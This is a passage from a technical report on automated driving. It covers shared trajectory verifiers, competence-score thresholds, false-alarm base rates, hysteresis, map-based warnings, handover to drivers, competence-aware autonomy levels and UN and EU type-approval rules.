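| Configuration | At-fault collisions | Scenarios with a score of zero | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its own safety check | 25 | 35 | 92.2 |
| FlowDrive* with its own safety check | 25 | 32 | 93.0 |
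| Both planners, no safety check | 40 | 38 | 92.8 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared verifier | 17 | 28 | 92.4 |
| FlowDrive* with the shared verifier | 15 | 23 | 93.4 |
| Both planners with the shared verifier | 16 | 17 | 94.2 |

Combining planners does not seem to explain the fall in collisions from 25 to 16, because each planner did about as well alone once it had the shared verifier and the stronger emergency brake. Le Large and colleagues reach the same conclusion and treat the differences between 15, 16 and 17 collisions as noise. Having two planners did reduce the number of scenarios with a score of zero. At least one proposal failed verification in 0.70 per cent of steps, but both failed in only 0.12 per cent, so in most steps with a failure the vehicle could follow the other planner instead of braking hard.

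The advantage was larger on interPlan, a set of 80 unusual scenarios. PDM-Closed scored 43, FlowDrive* scored 44, and the two combined scored 54. In the ten scenarios with crashed cars on the road, each planner scored zero alone, while the combination scored 30. At construction sites, all three scored about 18. Choosing between two planners helps little if neither can handle the situation.

Mosaic scores candidate trajectories without estimating FlowDrive*'s competence or experience, so the vehicle may follow the learned planner on a completely unfamiliar road if its trajectory scores well. Scoring trajectories may be the better approach wherever the rules cover the possible mistakes. A competence score might still help in the 52.6 per cent of steps where the two proposals scored equally and Mosaic defaulted to the learned planner. Mosaic could then choose the rule-based planner in unfamiliar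 places. Nobody has tested this, and a tie usually means that the choice makes little difference by Mosaic's measure.

A rule-based planner is not necessarily more reliable than a learned one in an unfamiliar place. In the new cities tested by Canevaro and colleagues, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed did better than the learned planners that imitate human drivers but far worse than CaRL, which is also learned. A low score for the learned planner therefore justifies switching only if engineers have evidence that the alternative is better in that kind of situation.

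### Setting a threshold

A threshold should depend on what the vehicle does when the score falls below it. Let p be the probability that the planner fails if it stays in control, and q the probability that the fallback fails. H is the harm caused by a failure, and C is the cost of using the fallback, such as delay and discomfort. Switching is worthwhile if

pH > qH + C, or p > q + C / H

If a rule-based planner fails in 2 of 1,000 cases, and switching to it is itself a thousandth as bad as a failure, the vehicle should switch when the learned planner's risk of failure exceeds 3 in 1,000. If the fallback is a sudden stop in dense traffic that leads to a collision in 3 of 100 cases, the threshold is above 3 in 100. A vehicle could therefore use several thresholds, responding mildly to a moderately low competence score and stopping only when the risk is much higher.

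To convert the competence score into a probability of failure, engineers would have to run the planner on scenes outside its training data, group the scenes by score and count the failures in each group. Without this conversion, a score of 0.3 does not mean that the planner succeeds in 30 per cent of such scenes. If the planner fails in one of every 1,000 scenes, a group needs about 30,000 scenes to contain 30 failures. Risk also has to rise as the score falls, but the miss rate in the Boston test did not consistently do so.

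### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very good observer raises mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose the planner fails in one scene of 1,000, and the observer flags 90 per cent of the failures and 5 per cent of the good scenes. The table shows what happens in 100,000 scenes.

| | Planner fails | Planner succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| No alarm | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |

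Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8 per cent, precede a failure. At one scene every half second, the observer would raise an alarm about every ten seconds on average. For half of the alarms to be correct, it could flag at most about one good scene in 1,100.

This hypothetical observer is also far better than TNO's. If its scores followed bell curves, its AUROC would be about 0.98, compared with the 0.56 to 0.60 estimated above for the Boston test.

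A 1.8 per cent chance of failure justifies some responses but not others. It is well above the 0.3 per cent limit for switching to the rule-based planner in the earlier example, but below the limit for a sudden stop. Handing over to a person is a difficult case because the harm grows with repetition. A driver who has taken over 50 times for no visible reason may be slow to react the next time.

One remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. If alarms in successive scenes were independent, requiring two in a row would raise the share of correct alarms from 1.8 to 24 per cent, and requiring three would raise it to 85 per cent. With three, the observer would catch 73 per cent of the failures instead of 90, assuming each dangerous situation lasts at least three scenes.

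Successive scenes are correlated, however. Half a second later, the vehicle is usually on the same road among the same road users, so the observer finds the same patterns and returns nearly the same score. If 80 per cent of false alarms and 95 per cent of correct ones are repeated in the next scene, waiting for a second alarm raises the share of correct alarms only to about 2 per cent. Waiting helps against brief errors, such as a vehicle that the sensors detect only for a moment. It does little when the observer is wrong about the place itself, and it delays the response by half a second each time.

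Hysteresis reduces rapid switching between the planner and the fallback by using a lower threshold for taking control away from the planner than for giving it back. In the busy intersection from the earlier example, the score is 0.34 while the vehicle is moving and 0.49 while it stands still. With a single threshold of 0.4, the planner would regain control whenever the vehicle stopped and lose it whenever the vehicle pulled away. If the vehicle switches off the planner below 0.4 and switches it back on only above 0.6, the fallback stays in control until the vehicle has left the intersection. The drawback is that the fallback also drives through some scenes that the planner could have handled.

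### Warning from the map

A low score is more useful when it comes earlier, even if it is no more accurate. TNO's graph reaches only 50 metres, which gives a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h at most 3.6 seconds of warning. That is enough time to slow down, but not to hand control to a person who is reading.

The vehicle can use its map to predict low competence far ahead. Seven of the nine patterns depend only on the road and the vehicle's position on it. The other two record whether there is a vehicle ahead or behind, which makes four possible combinations for each place on the route. Before the drive begins, the software could look up how many training examples match each combination. If almost none match any of the four, it can predict low competence at that place whatever the traffic. At 50 km/h, 500 metres' notice gives the vehicle 36 seconds to change its route, slow down gently or prepare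 the driver.

Because these responses have milder consequences than a late one, the vehicle can tolerate more false alarms. A map-based alarm may also be correct more often. If the planner fails on one in five trips through a roundabout and every roundabout triggers an alarm, one alarm in five is correct. The map cannot provide early warning of a crowd on the road or a vehicle driving the wrong way.

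### Handing over to a person

A handover works only if the person can drive better than the vehicle at that moment. The EU-funded MEDIATOR project (2019 to 2023) therefore treated the person and the automation as two possible drivers, either of which may be unfit. Its system estimates how long the automation can continue and how long the person needs to become ready, then compares the two times.

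A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h will reach an unfamiliar roundabout 250 metres ahead in 18 seconds. A driver who is watching the road and needs five seconds can take over in time, but if the driver is asleep and needs a minute, the vehicle should slow down or stop before the roundabout. Competence scores calculated along the route would show how much time remains, which a score for the present scene alone doesn't.

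A supervisor developed in Madrid starts from the number of good options the vehicle has. In a roundabout scene from Medina Lee's thesis at the Technical University of Madrid, the software evaluates 1,464 valid trajectories. It rates each one for safety, utility, length, and comfort both along and across the direction of travel. A trajectory is suitable if all five ratings are above their minimums.

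The number of suitable trajectories indicates how complex the scene is, and therefore how closely a person should be involved. If hundreds are suitable, the vehicle can still continue after another car's unexpected movement rules out a few, but if only three are suitable, the driver should probably be ready to take over. This measure is closer to the vehicle's task than TNO's count of objects, but it does not depend on the planner's training. An empty roundabout may offer many suitable trajectories even if the learned planner was never trained on roundabouts.

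The driver's own competence also matters. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues aimed to help licensing organisations assess whether drivers can use such systems. They ran a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, where a person secretly does the work of the automation. Eight professional driving assessors used what appeared to be an automated vehicle in real traffic jams, and thought aloud while supervising the system and responding to requests to take over. Because all eight were highly experienced, their reactions would be a poor guide to how quickly an ordinary driver takes over.

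### Learning when to ask

Competence-aware systems, which Connor Basich, Justin Svegliato and colleagues proposed in 2020, use people's reactions to learn how much autonomy to take. The system chooses an action and a level of autonomy together. At the lowest level, a person performs the action. At the second, the system asks for permission before acting. At the third, it acts while a person supervises and can intervene, and at the highest it acts alone.

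The model has three parts. The first describes the task's possible situations and actions, with the cost and likely results of each action. The second lists the levels of autonomy and where the system may use each one. The third predicts how the person will react, for example by approving an action, refusing it or taking over, and how much effort this will take. The software then looks for the plan with the lowest expected total cost. It updates its predictions after each reaction, so it can ask less often where people nearly always approve.

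Suppose asking for permission carries a penalty of 1, supervision 0.2 and an intervention 10. If p is the probability of an intervention, acting under supervision has an expected penalty of 0.2 + 10p, which is lower than the penalty for asking when p is below 0.08. A vehicle whose passenger has rejected three of its first ten plans for passing a parked van should keep asking. If people have rejected only two of the last 100 such plans, it can act under supervision.

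Competence in this model is the level of autonomy that would be best if the system could predict the person's reactions perfectly, so it depends on how people judge the vehicle's actions. TNO's score depends on the training data instead. Human feedback can reveal bad driving that a count of training examples misses, but it can also be wrong, since a nervous passenger may reject safe plans and an inattentive one may approve dangerous ones. Asking for permission takes time, so it suits a vehicle waiting behind an obstacle better than one entering a roundabout at 30 km/h. In a new kind of place, people's first reactions may come too late to prevent an accident, whereas a count can warn of low competence before the vehicle has been there.

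### Legal duties at the edge of the ODD

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane while the driver does something else but remains available. It applies on roads without pedestrians or cyclists where a barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The system must recognise every situation in which it has to return control to the driver, and the manufacturer must declare the types of situation that trigger a request for the driver to take over.

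For a planned event (one known in advance, such as the motorway exit), the request must come early enough for the vehicle to stop before that point if the driver does not respond. For an unplanned event, such as unexpected roadworks, the request must come as soon as the system detects the event. The system keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver still has not responded, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally brings the vehicle to a stop. The manoeuvre may begin no earlier than ten seconds after the request, except after a severe failure, and braking should normally not exceed 4 m/s².

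At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the vehicle covers 361 metres in those ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s². Unless it slows down earlier, the request must therefore come at least 524 metres before a planned event. A graph that covers 50 metres is far too small for this.

EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has set type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The system must recognise the boundaries of its ODD, anticipate leaving it and bring the vehicle to a safe state when it can no longer continue.

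A proposed UN regulation on automated driving systems is intended to cover many more kinds of vehicle and road. It relies heavily on the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe, and on monitoring vehicles after release. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations scheduled a vote on it for June 2026. Under the UN agreement on vehicle regulations, countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them, so the regulation could not enter into force before the end of 2026 even if the vote took place on schedule.

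### A competence score as evidence

None of these rules requires a competence score, but a manufacturer could use one to trigger a request to the driver. The manufacturer would have to convince the approval authority that the trigger works, and a correlation of about −0.1 with planner errors would be weak evidence. The nine patterns are also unsuitable for lane keeping on motorways. Roundabouts, intersections and pedestrian crossings hardly occur there, so the only patterns left are the straight road, the vehicle ahead and the vehicle behind. With so few combinations, nearly every scene would count as familiar.

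Repeated handovers are also a poor remedy for low competence inside the ODD. If the planner cannot handle roundabouts, the manufacturer should either train it on them or remove them from the ODD. Counting how often each road situation appears in the training data could help the manufacturer decide before the vehicle goes on sale. The counting software does not have to run in real time for this, and engineers can test the planner directly on situations with low counts.

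The score could also become evidence after an accident. AIthena recommends standard tests for "uncertainty/competence reporting at runtime" and a standard way to tell users about a system's limits and the need for a handover. It also recommends that automated vehicles log their uncertainty for investigators. These recommendations are addressed to policymakers and are not legally binding. If a manufacturer followed them and a log showed a very low score just before a crash, investigators would ask why the vehicle had continued. The answer would depend on the threshold, which the manufacturer would need test results to justify.
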